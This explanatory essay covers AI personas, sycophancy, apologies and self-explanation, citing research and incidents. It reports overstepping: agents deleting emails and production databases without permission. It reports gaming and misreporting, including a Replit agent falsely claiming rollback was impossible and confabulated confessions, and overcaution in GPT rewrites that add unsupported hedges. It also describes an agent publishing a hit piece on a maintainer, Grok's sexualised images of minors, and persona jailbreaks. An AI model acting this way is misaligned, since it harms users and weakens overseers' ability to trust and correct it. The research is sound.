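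Drift from the assistant persona does not always lead to harm. The researchers combined 275 roles with 10 harmless opening questions, then followed each opening with 440 harmful requests. Models complied more often when the opening had moved them away from the assistant, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon was more willing to help with harmful requests. When someone challenges a model, it therefore matters which character the model has moved towards as well as how far it has moved.

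### The agent that attacked a matplotlib volunteer

Matplotlib is a volunteer-maintained library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small change intended to make it faster. An agent called "MJ Rathbun" operated the account, running on OpenClaw, software that lets a model work largely unattended. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the submission. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and that he had written up this task for beginners to learn from.

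On 11 February the agent published a post of about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of gatekeeping. It linked to the post under its rejected code and added, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib" (Willison, 2026). After further discussion, the maintainers decided that the code's speed gain was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to be worth having.

Many people criticised the agent. Shambaugh replied on the project's page that accusing a maintainer of prejudice was a wholly inappropriate response to a rejection, but he did not ban the account. About a quarter of the comments he saw elsewhere took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its post. The agent then published another post, which its heading called a truce and Willison describes as an apology. It continued to submit code to other projects and to blog about them.

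The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he called the project a "social experiment", apologised to Shambaugh "if" it had harmed him, and published the agent's persona file, SOUL.md. The file opens by calling the agent a "scientific programming God". Its instructions include "Don't stand down. If you're right, you're right!", followed by advice not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate you". It also has instructions to have strong opinions and stop hedging, and a rule against being "an asshole", which the attack plainly broke.

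The instruction to stand firm, read literally, applies only when the agent is right. But the agent had to judge whether it was right with a context window that described it as a programming god and warned it about bullies. That description makes a maintainer's refusal look more like intimidation than information about the project's rules. The file has no corresponding instruction for when the agent is wrong.

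However, the persona file explains the post's hostility better than it explains why the agent wrote a post at all. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces the operator's statement from Shambaugh's blog. In it, the operator says he had told the agent to blog frequently and to document its dealings on GitHub. With those instructions, even an agent with a mild persona might well have written about the rejection.

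How much a human contributed remains uncertain. The operator says he did not order the attack or read the post before it went out. When told of a comment, he usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". However, in Longterm Wiki's copy of his statement, the line between his two denials reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The context suggests a missing "not", but as written the line is an admission. Shambaugh believes the agent probably wrote the post unprompted. Willison also thought this plausible, but noted that an owner can easily prompt an agent to behave this way while keeping full control of it.

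No one can tell which model was responsible, either. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company saw everything the agent did, and the AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun* entry lists neither the operator nor the model as identified. The agent could also edit its own persona file. OpenClaw's default version encourages agents to have opinions and be resourceful, so some of the file's lines came from the software. Without an edit history, no one can tell whether the operator or the agent added "Don't stand down".

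The truce post is just as hard to interpret. The operator says that when the agent reported negative feedback, he told it, "You should act more professional." If he sent that before the truce, the agent may have been following his instruction, so its change of course is weak evidence of how the persona handled criticism from strangers. Researchers could at least test the file's effect by giving several models the same rejection, with and without the line about standing down, and counting the hostile replies.

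### Grok's search for a surname

In the matplotlib case, the persona came from a file. The newer Grok 4 got part of its persona from the web in July 2025, when it searched for its own surname, found the "MechaHitler" meme and repeated it. Anyone who posted a screenshot of that answer added another page that later searches could find.

The underlying weakness was that neither training nor the prompt had settled the persona's surname, so any text that reached the context window could supply one. The persona's opinions were also unsettled. According to the xAI statement that Willison (2025) quoted, when users asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked up what xAI or Elon Musk had said to match the company.

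xAI changed the prompts in response. One new line required answers to come from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". That ought to make retraction easier, since it frees a new session from having to agree with an old one. Another change dealt with questions about Grok's "identity, behavior, or preferences". On these, "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted", and Grok was to avoid searching and present the identity it already knew. xAI later added that this applied "even when asked".

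A rule like this makes sense because, without one, enough people posting the same joke could rename a chatbot or give it new values. Serious publications can also be wrong about an AI's conduct. During the matplotlib affair, Ars Technica published quotations attributed to Shambaugh and later admitted that AI had fabricated them.

But the rule doesn't distinguish between Grok's identity and its past actions. xAI can decide Grok's name and values, and a stranger's post shouldn't change them. What Grok posted last Tuesday is a matter of fact, and a model with no memory of other sessions can only learn it from outside sources.

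| Question to Grok | Where the answer lies | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| What is your surname? | Nowhere, since it has none | Useful: it keeps the meme out |
| Did you call yourself "MechaHitler"? | Public posts and news reports | Harmful: it blocks the best evidence |
| Did you get this photograph wrong yesterday? | Yesterday's thread and fact checks | Harmful if Grok treats the question as one about its behaviour |
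| Where did someone take this photograph? | Fact checks and the photographer's record | None, because the question is not about Grok |

A user who asks where the Gaza photograph that AAP checked comes from may get the fact check. If the user instead asks whether Grok misidentified the photograph the day before, the question is about Grok's behaviour, so the same article counts as a third-party source that Grok should not trust. Pasting the article into the thread would avoid the ban on searching, but Grok would still be under instruction to distrust it. This follows from the wording of the rule, which Grok may not always apply so strictly.

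If Grok's instructions stop it from looking up its past posts and tell it to rely on what it already knows, it may confidently claim that it would never say such things, because its context window contains nothing about those posts. Marks and colleagues discuss a similar choice in training a model to keep its system prompt private. They prefer that the model say it can't disclose the prompt rather than falsely claim not to know it, because rewarding the falsehood would encourage the model to write a character who lies. Grok could similarly say that its instructions stop it from looking up its past posts. It would be even better to narrow the rule so that outside sources can't define Grok's name and values, but Grok can weigh them as evidence of what it posted.

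### Does staying in character mean defending the past?

There is a reasonable case for a chatbot that stands by what it has said. Users need to know what they are dealing with, and a chatbot that changes its position after every complaint hardly has a character. According to Marks and colleagues, a model tries to continue its text as a plausible speaker would, and plausible speakers rarely contradict themselves without a reason.

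The argument fails because it confuses consistent statements with consistent dispositions. A character is closer to a rule for responding to circumstances than to a list of past responses:

reply = f(evidence available, situation).

A model whose persona stays the same may still have to change its reply when the evidence changes. A doctor who revises a diagnosis after seeing a new scan is still the same person, and ignoring the scan would be out of character for a good doctor. Only a character whose defining trait is never giving way has to defend an output after good evidence against it arrives, and even MJ Rathbun's file did not quite describe such a character.

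Maiya and colleagues provide some evidence that a model can keep a character without continuing the behaviour from earlier in the conversation. They had the original model, without character training, write the first answer, then had a version trained on one of 11 characters respond to "Tell me more." A classifier trained to recognise the characters checked whether the second answer matched the intended one. The scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.95 for Gemma 3 4B. Versions with only the first stage of character training scored 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84. The full training apparently made the models less likely to copy the manner of the previous answer.

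However, a model can change its manner more easily than a factual claim. The first answers were ordinary helpful text that nobody objected to, and a sarcastic follow-up need not contradict anything in them. The experiments on GPT-4o's essays and Gemma's latitudes show that models tend to agree with themselves, and a self-correcting character has to overcome that tendency.

### Training a character to correct itself

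A persona could be defined by consistently checking disputed outputs and correcting those that were wrong, rather than by standing its ground. It would also need to take responsibility for the earlier output. Attributing a bad post to some other character would protect the persona's image but leave readers unsure whether the post still stands.

Apologising readily is a different trait. One of the characters that Maiya and colleagues trained was "remorseful", a timid, over-apologetic assistant in constant need of reassurance. A model like that might withdraw 95% of its wrong answers when challenged, and 95% of its right ones too. What matters is the difference,

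P(withdraw if wrong) − P(withdraw if right),

which in this invented case is zero. A character that withdrew 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones would apologise less and be far more useful.

Some results suggest that developers could instil such a trait. Maiya and colleagues' method starts with about ten first-person statements, and in one of those for the "humorous" character, it already acknowledges its own imperfections. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a written specification of their intended behaviour, before the usual training on examples. Two models with identical later training could then adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed. Anthropic found that training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, improved behaviour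 in situations quite unlike those in the texts. Wang and colleagues needed only about 120 examples of secure code to reverse almost all the misalignment that 6,000 insecure examples had caused. This is encouraging for repairing misaligned models, but it also suggests that a small amount of training can change a model's character.

A model that practised retracting in textbook disputes might still fail in a hostile thread. When Anthropic trained models on situations resembling its tests, their scores on those tests improved, but their results on separate audits did not. The evidence from Maiya and colleagues is also limited, because they worked only with models of under 10 billion parameters and used other models instead of people to judge the characters. In tests by Lu and colleagues, models that otherwise almost never gave harmful answers gave them 65% to 89% of the time when a prompt assigned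 a harmful persona. Those are older open models, and current ones may resist better, but the result still shows that a well-established default character can be easy to displace.

Lu and colleagues tried holding the character in place while the model was running. They call the method activation capping, and it changes the activations h at certain layers according to

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

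where v is the assistant direction, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activations point along it, and τ is a minimum. If the model is above the minimum, nothing changes, and if it falls below, the software moves it back up. This reduced harmful answers to persona-based prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. It might also stop an angry user from turning a careful assistant into a combative one. But capping can only preserve the default character, so a model whose default is to defend its mistakes would go on defending them.

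## Why models give way, and why an apology may change nothing

Some chatbots withdraw a correct answer because someone objected, which is the opposite mistake to doubling down. In an example from Alnasser and colleagues, a user rejects London as the capital of the UK, and the model apologises and switches to Edinburgh. The usual explanation is that developers train models on human approval, and people tend to approve of replies that agree with them. Recent evidence supports part of this explanation, but approval is probably not the only cause.

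### How training on approval can reward agreement

Once a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it on example conversations and then on human preferences. In a common form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If people often choose replies that agree with a mistaken user, the reward model learns to give those replies high scores.

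People do seem to prefer agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that raters favoured replies matching the user's beliefs, even after adjusting for truthfulness and other qualities. Agreement may seem kinder, or the rater may share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues suspect the problem is worse when the person who wrote the message also rates the replies.

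They also show how training can turn a mild preference into a strong tendency. A typical reward model gives each reply a score r so that

P(raters prefer reply A to reply B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Ideally, training then changes the probability of each reply according to

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × r),

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If all agreeing replies have one score and all correcting replies have another, the two formulas combine into

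odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (odds that raters prefer agreement)^β.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model agrees with a certain false belief 30% of the time and that raters prefer the agreeing reply in 60% of comparisons. Training with β = 1 raises the rate of agreement to 39%, and stronger training with β = 4 raises it to 68%. If raters instead preferred the correction in 60% of comparisons, the stronger training would cut the rate to 8%. If raters preferred agreement but the model started out agreeing only 1% of the time, the stronger training would raise the rate to only about 5%. Raters' approval therefore increases false agreement most when the model was already unsure.

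Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models give higher scores to replies that agree with a mistaken user than to replies that correct the user. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's answer, and generated 64 replies of each kind per question. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, and slightly more often when the user had written "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The researchers then generated several replies per question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made agreement with the user's mistake more common on the questions where the scores favoured agreement, and rarer on the others, which were the majority.

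### Other sources of the tendency

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. In one test, the models answered questions about mathematics and medicine and then faced increasingly forceful rebuttals. The table shows how often, in percent, the models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

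| Model | Before assistant training | After example conversations | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |

Preference training raised the rate in one model and lowered it in two. The researchers also tested whether the models echoed users' opinions and whether they flattered users when giving advice. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The example conversations probably contributed more, partly because training used 7 to 43 times as many of them as preference comparisons.

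This does not completely rule out human approval as a cause of sycophancy. Larger models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the example conversations, so the small models may have picked up the effects of approval from them. The preferred replies in the preference data also leaned further towards sycophancy than the rejected ones in all three models. The largest commercial models may also differ from these small ones.

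*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates deferring to a claim in the prompt from dropping an answer because the user objected, two habits that such tests can mix together. In 13 versions of open models, even raw text predictors deferred to claims in the prompt. Dropping an answer because of an objection was largely absent from the raw predictors but present in every version with assistant training. This finding can be consistent with the high rates in the table's first column. The rebuttals that Yang and colleagues used came with arguments and citations, so their raw predictors may have been deferring to those claims rather than to the objection itself.

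### From "Are you sure?" to current models

Researchers were already measuring this behaviour in 2023. Sharma and colleagues challenged assistants' answers by asking "are you sure?", and Laban and colleagues did much the same in their FlipFlop experiment. According to Alnasser and colleagues' summary of the FlipFlop results, models reversed their answers about 46% of the time and their accuracy fell by 17% on average. Those models are long out of date, and a single reversal rate doesn't separate cases where a model corrected a mistake from cases where it gave in to pressure.

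In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) separately measured the effects of two kinds of pushback on eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They replayed about 760,000 short conversations, each with a question, the model's answer and one line from a user, and compared each with the same conversation without that line. Some lines stated the opposite view, while others disputed the answer without offering an alternative. The table shows how many percentage points each kind added to the rate at which four of the models changed their verdict on everyday moral questions.

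| Model | User states the opposite view fairly confidently | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

How easily a model gave way to a stated opinion barely predicted how it responded to a bare objection. Claude Opus 5 changed little under either. Insults swayed the models less than civil objections did.

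Models also gave way much more often on questions where their own answers varied from one attempt to the next. A stated opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on these questions than on those they always answered the same way. But models could still give way on questions they answered consistently. Claude Sonnet 5 said in all 21 trials that it was acceptable to clean an open wound with water, yet one fairly confident contrary opinion made it call this wrong.

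Moral questions have no agreed answers, so Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models arithmetic problems. When a user objected, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often worked through the problem again. The share of its replies that showed calculations rose from 15% without an objection to between 70% and 91% under most of the civil objections, and the large majority of those replies ended with the right answer. Sonnet abandoned wrong answers far more often than right ones, so its reversal rate alone would have made it look unreliable for correcting itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing calculations, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

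Huang and Zhang ran nine of the eleven models with reasoning off or at a minimum, which probably matters. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that even an objection that contains no information can be useful feedback if the model has space to reason before it answers. For short factual answers, however, *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that such objections led models to drop correct answers but not to fix wrong ones. The type of question may explain the difference, since a model can redo a sum, but if it has the wrong date for a battle, thinking for longer may not produce the right one.

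Simply training models to resist users could therefore backfire. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separately measures how often a model drops a right answer when the user offers no new information and how often it corrects a wrong answer when the user supplies evidence. Training that reduces the first can also reduce the second, so the model sticks to wrong answers despite the evidence.

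### Six ways to challenge a model

In public, people dispute a chatbot's facts, question whether it knows what it is talking about, or accuse it of putting someone in danger. Alnasser and colleagues wrote scripts for six kinds of challenge, each in a mild, medium and strong version.

| What the user disputes | Example | Type of answer challenged |
|---|---|---|
| The truth of the claim | "That's completely false." | Facts |
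| The evidence for it | "That's baseless." | Facts, explanations, advice |
| The model's competence | "Your reasoning is flawed." | Facts, explanations, advice |
| Its fit with expert opinion | "That contradicts standard interpretations." | Explanations, advice |
| The model's right to advise | "You're not qualified to advise on this." | Advice |
| The consequences | "That advice could cause real harm." | Advice |

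The questions covered seven subjects, including health, law and religion. Fourteen models produced 32,340 replies, which another model coded on the four scales. Models thanked, praised, apologised to or otherwise sided with the user in 85% of replies and openly pushed back in only 2.3%, yet they kept the original claim in 65%. They still presented themselves as the authority in 75% of replies. They gave reasons in just over half of the replies but named a source in only 12%.

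When models gave up that authority, it was usually in response to requests for advice. They referred the user to an outside expert or source in 28% of those replies, compared with 6% for facts and 3% for explanations. The rate was 57% for health advice and 49% for legal advice, but about 14% for politics and religion, probably because those topics have no obvious professional to recommend.

The kind of challenge made a modest difference on average. Questioning the evidence made models slightly more likely to keep their claims, particularly in advice, where the rate rose by 9.4 percentage points. Telling a model it was not qualified to advise lowered the rate by 6.7 points.

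Models sometimes reacted in opposite ways. When users said that advice could cause harm, GPT-5.2 kept its claim 24.5 points less often than it usually did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its claim 19.9 points more often. Because each change is measured against the model's own average, the two figures don't show which model kept more of its advice overall. The averages also include facts and explanations, so part of the gap may come from how the models treat advice in general. GPT-5.2 hardly ever abandoned a claim outright, so it probably softened most of the disputed advice without withdrawing it.

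Neither reaction is always right. The scripted accusation gave no reason to think the advice was dangerous, which favours keeping the advice, but when the stakes are high, even slight doubt can justify changing it. One user, who had migraines three to four times a week, told a model that its advice could cause real harm. The model apologised, said that headaches this frequent were a warning sign and recommended a professional evaluation. The new answer was probably better, even though the user had supplied no new facts.

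Factual questions are easier to judge. About 96% of the first answers were correct, so a model was usually right to stand by its answer. Sonnet 4.6 kept its claims 22.8 points more often than usual when users said its facts were wrong, while the small model DeepSeek 7B kept them 25 points less often. Most of DeepSeek's extra concessions on these questions must have replaced or weakened correct answers. The advice and explanations had no comparable check for correctness.

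### What an apology tells the reader

Someone who reads "I apologise for the error" in a thread would reasonably assume that the chatbot had changed its answer. Alnasser and colleagues' results show how unreliable that assumption is. Models apologised explicitly in 32.7% of replies. They kept the original claim in 58.7% of those replies and in 68.1% of the rest. Overall, that gives

0.327 × 58.7% + 0.673 × 68.1% = 65.0%.

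Before seeing the reply, a reader should put the chance that the claim is unchanged at about 65%. If the reply includes an apology, the chance falls only to about 59%, so the model is still more likely than not to have kept the claim it seems to withdraw.

An apology is weak evidence that a model has changed its claim. By the same figures, models apologised in 38.6% of the replies that changed the claim and 29.5% of those that kept it, so an apology is only 1.3 times as likely when the claim has changed. By Bayes' rule, that ratio would have to be about 17 for an apology to make a reader 90% confident of a change.

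Even when models changed a claim, they rarely retracted it fully, and they replaced the claim in only 1.5% of all replies. Even if all of those replies included an apology, fewer than one apology in 20 came with a replacement. Few of the factual answers needed replacing, but apologies for the rest were unwarranted. One model said that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. When the user doubted the year, it answered, "You are right! The Berlin Wall fell in 1989," and apologised for the error.

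Models apologized in 22.5% of replies to mild challenges and 42.4% of replies to strong ones, but the share of replies that changed a claim did not rise to match. An apology is therefore better evidence of the user's tone than of a change in the answer.

How strongly an apology signals a concession also depends on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 conceded in more than half of its apologies, whereas Grok 4.1 kept its claim in over 85% of them. Since Grok kept about 90% of its claims anyway, its apologies were almost no evidence that it had conceded. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because human coders often disagreed about whether a model had kept a claim or merely softened it. They agreed 97% of the time on whether a reply contained an apology.

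Training may preserve apologies because people like them. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest positive predictor of whether undergraduates kept using it, while statements about its limitations predicted that they would stop. The students who stayed may have been the ones who checked answers and complained about mistakes, and so prompted apologies. But if users do reward an apology whether or not a correction follows, training on their approval will produce more apologies and not necessarily more corrections.

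What models do can also differ from what they write. *From Apology to Action* (2026) describes repeated games in which AI agents could cooperate with a partner or exploit it, then apologise and pay compensation. After exploiting a partner, GPT-5.5 and Gemini often paid compensation and went back to cooperating. But agents could also apologise, pay and then exploit the same partner again, so the paper recommends judging an apology by the agent's next move.

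### Grok's two letters

Users can also ask for the apology itself. On 28 December 2025, during the wave of undressed images, Grok made a sexualised picture of two girls whose ages it later estimated at 12 to 16. A few days later, a user told it to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". Grok addressed its letter to "Dear Community", expressed deep regret and admitted "a failure in safeguards". When another user asked for "a defiant non-apology", Grok gave an answer, reproduced by Techdirt, that dismissed the image as "just pixels", advised critics to log off and ended "Unapologetically, Grok". According to *No, Grok can't really "apologize" for posting non-consensual sexual images*, the two letters appeared within 24 hours. Some users had the apology rewritten in the voice of the Star Wars character Jar Jar Binks.

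Less obvious prompts also shaped the answers. When a user asked whether Grok had produced such pictures of minors, it acknowledged "isolated cases" and said that xAI had safeguards, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images*. Another user complained that they had warned xAI for days without a response. *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (Belanger, 2026) reports that Grok agreed that a company could face penalties for ignoring such warnings. Grok thus described the same events as deeply regrettable, a fuss about pixels, a few isolated cases or a possible crime, depending on who asked and how.

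The calculation for ordinary apologies applies here in an extreme form. If Grok writes a remorseful letter almost every time someone requests one, the letter is about equally likely whether or not anything has changed, so it should barely affect a reader's beliefs about that. Other evidence indicated that little had changed. Techdirt cites a WIRED count from several days later of at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress on Grok's account in under five minutes. X's first official response offered no apology and blamed the users who had requested illegal images, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026).

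In at least one exchange, Grok did not write what the latest user wanted. The comedian and troll known as dril asked it to "backpedal on this apology" and to call its critics paedophiles. Belanger quotes Grok's refusal: "No can do—my apology stands." Grok added that calling people names was not its style.

There are simpler explanations for the refusal than that Grok meant the apology. The request combined a withdrawal with a vile accusation against real people, and Grok may have refused because of the accusation. The two requests were also worded differently. Asking for a defiant letter sets a writing task, whereas "backpedal" asks the speaker to reverse itself. If the apology was visible in the thread, Grok would also have been continuing a text in which it had just apologised, and Kumaran and colleagues found that models tend to stick to their own answers when those are visible. The refusal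 may also have been chance, since it happened only once.

Someone could test these explanations by asking Grok many times to withdraw the apology, with and without the insult and with and without the apology in view. If Grok refused only when the request included the insult, we would learn nothing about the apology from the refusal. Leading prompts clearly don't always work, and refusing in one thread did not commit Grok anywhere else. Grok told dril that the apology stood, but the defiant letter remained on the same account.

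### Retreating before anyone objects

A model can also give way to criticism that nobody has made yet. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT so that each paragraph would hold up under peer review. They then looked for qualifications that nothing in the paragraph supported and checked whether each original claim had survived.

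Newer GPT models retreated more. In paragraphs that analysed results, the original authors wrote 0.04 unsupported qualifications per 100 words and GPT-6 Astra wrote 1.30. Across all paragraphs, Astra softened 38% of the authors' claims. It retracted 7.9%, writing that they did not hold as stated or had not been shown. No other model retracted more than 1%.

How much the models retreated depended on the request. When asked only to polish the text, they added almost no unsupported qualifications. They added the most when told to address the concerns a reviewer was likely to raise, and far fewer when asked to maximise the chance of acceptance. But the prospect of review cannot be the only cause, because a request for scientific accuracy that did not mention review produced about 80% of the effect in Astra. Explicit criticism had a stronger effect on retractions. After writing their own critical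 review of the paragraph and revising the paragraph in response, three GPT models retracted between 11% and 25% of the authors' claims, while Claude Opus 5.5 retracted 1.2%.

Many of Astra's retractions were warranted. Two doctoral students compared 58 claims with the full papers, without knowing which model had rewritten the claims. They agreed that Astra had changed 48 of them, and that 28 of those changes were warranted and 10 unnecessary. Every change to a claim that both students considered overstated or contradicted was warranted. Astra was less careful with the caveats it added. Of 60 unsupported caveats, mostly from Astra, both students judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong.

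One unnecessary change concerned a paper's finding that summaries of articles from the journal eLife simplified the originals more than other summaries did. The paper's readability measurements had confirmed this, but Astra, which had seen only the paragraph, replaced the finding with the statement that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". If a chatbot revises its own answers this way, people have less to object to but also get less information.

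Two AI reviewers gave higher scores to the versions that addressed a reviewer's concerns. When Liao and colleagues removed only the unsupported qualifications, the scores fell by an average of 0.82 points out of 10, though some of that fall may reflect other content lost in the cuts. But four doctoral students found Astra's defensive versions harder to read than its polished ones, and rated the authors' apparent certainty at 3.4 out of 5 in the defensive versions and 4.4 in the polished ones. The researchers could not tell what in the training causes models to add unnecessary qualifications. They advise against training models on AI reviewers' scores without checking the added qualifications against the evidence, since such scores can reward a model for sounding needlessly cautious.

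## What a model can truthfully say about why it erred and what will change

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent was sorting email for Summer Yue, whom Tom's Hardware identifies as director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent trashed or archived hundreds of messages without showing her a plan, and that she could stop it only by killing its processes. She asked whether it remembered her instruction to wait for approval. It replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." It apologised, told her it had written a hard rule into its memory, and promised, "It won't happen again."

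Chatbot apologies often include a claim about why the error happened and a claim about what will change. Either claim can be true or false, whether or not a machine can regret anything.

Yue gave a different explanation in a post quoted by Willison. She wrote that the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software shortens older text to make room in the context window. Her instruction was lost in the shortening. If she is right, the agent did not knowingly break a rule, because the rule was no longer in the text it was working from. Its "I remember" is also doubtful, because Yue's question restated the instruction and the agent could agree with her without any other record of it.

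An explanation of an error is informative only if a different cause would have led to a different explanation. The agent could have written the same confession whether compaction removed the instruction or the agent read the instruction and disregarded it. An AI can keep a promise to change only if something lasts beyond the conversation and affects what it does later, which the agent's saved rule might do but its apology could not.

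### What a model can consult

When someone asks a model why it made a mistake, it can use the text in its context window and anything its tools can fetch.

| Source | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation so far | What the user asked and what the model wrote | Why the model wrote that and not something else |
| The model's instructions | Whether the output broke a rule or followed a bad one | Whether the rule caused the output |
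| Logs of commands and their results | Which actions ran, and in what order | The reasons for them |
| Notes and memory files | What an earlier session recorded | What that session left out or got wrong |
| Published incident reports | What the developer or an investigator found | Whether this output had the same cause |

This list leaves out the model's weights. They help produce every reply, but the model cannot read them, and a printout of billions of numbers would explain very little. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues needed a special tool to trace GPT-4o's bad behaviour to a "toxic persona", which GPT-4o could not have found by rereading its own answers.

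A model also can't see other sessions unless a memory feature or a search brings them in. AI Weirdness shows how easily a model makes up an explanation for what it can't see. In new chats, the blog's author asked ChatGPT to explain advice it had never given. Asked why it had recommended planting radishes too late, it said it had used generic timing better suited to tomatoes or beans, and promised to tailor its advice to radishes in future. Asked why it had approved the sale of a cow for three beans, it suggested "a subconscious bias" towards stories in which bad deals turn out well.

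Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a plausible account of one's own conduct without knowing what caused it. Nobody would believe the story about the cow, but a gardener would have no reason to doubt the one about the radishes. ChatGPT can write a sensible explanation for advice it never gave, so a sensible explanation from the model is not much evidence of what happened.

### Grok's suspension and Replit's lost database

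On 11 August 2025 X briefly suspended Grok's account. After the account returned, Grok dismissed a screenshot of the suspension as "a fake", according to Rizwan (2025), in *Grok Pulled Offline, Then Reappears. Did Israel-Gaza Comments Spark It?* It also told users that X had suspended it for saying that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza, and accused Elon Musk of "censoring me", as Prothom Alo's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* reports. Gizmodo (2025) counted at least three contradictory explanations. Musk called the suspension a "dumb error" and said that even Grok did not know the reason, according to Amin (2025), in *Why Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Was Suspended On X?*

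At most one of the contradictory explanations can be right, and X published no account detailed enough to settle which. Musk was probably right that Grok did not know the reason, because X's staff or software had made the decision about the account, and the reason could reach Grok only if someone put it in a prompt or published it.

Grok came closer to an honest answer in a reply quoted by The Hill's *Grok account briefly suspended on X* (2025). It wrote that the reason for the suspension "remains unclear" because neither X nor xAI had made a statement. It then accurately reported that Grok "itself claimed" in deleted posts that its comments on Gaza were the cause. But it also stated as fact, without giving a source, that the comments had broken X's rules on hateful conduct. Grok may have relied on a guess from an earlier session, despite xAI's instruction to distrust outside sources about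 Grok's behaviour.

Replit's coding agent was wrong about something that it or its user could have tested. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out the agent when it deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes, including records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent admitted running commands without permission, said it had panicked when queries came back empty, and called the episode "a catastrophic failure on my part".

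It also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, was "impossible in this case" and that it had destroyed every version of the database, as he recalled in a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database. He tried a rollback anyway, and it worked.

Some claims in the agent's confession were therefore easier to check than others. A log could confirm that the agent had run the commands and that a freeze was in force, and trying a rollback could show whether the data was lost. But no ordinary record could show that the agent had panicked. People often say they panicked when they explain rash acts, so a model is likely to write the same in a confession, whether or not anything in the model resembled panic.

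The false claim also made the agent look worse than it was. A model writing like a remorseful engineer can exaggerate the damage as easily as play it down, so its confession may be false even though a liar would normally try to look better. If Lemkin had believed this confession, he might have rebuilt by hand a database that he could have restored. He told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's account.

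A similar case in April 2026 involved PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. An agent from the coding company Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the firm's production database and backups with a single call to the firm's cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The article's title comes from the agent's written confession. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records that the deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage.

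If an agent's instructions and a log of its actions are both in its context window, it can compare them and have good grounds for reporting that they conflict. The owner can then see which safeguard failed. The comparison doesn't explain why the agent acted against its instructions, and an agent that gives a reason may well be guessing.

### Can a model observe its own workings?

A model might still have information about itself that is not in any text. Its activations represent, among other things, what it is about to write. If it could detect and report what these activations represent, some of its explanations would be more than guesses. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments that Anthropic ran on this in 2025.

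Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. That dependence must be internal, so a model that infers its state by rereading its own output doesn't qualify, since any other reader could do the same. Finally, the model must represent the state as its own, rather than just produce a word that the state makes likely. The experiments give only indirect evidence on this last condition.

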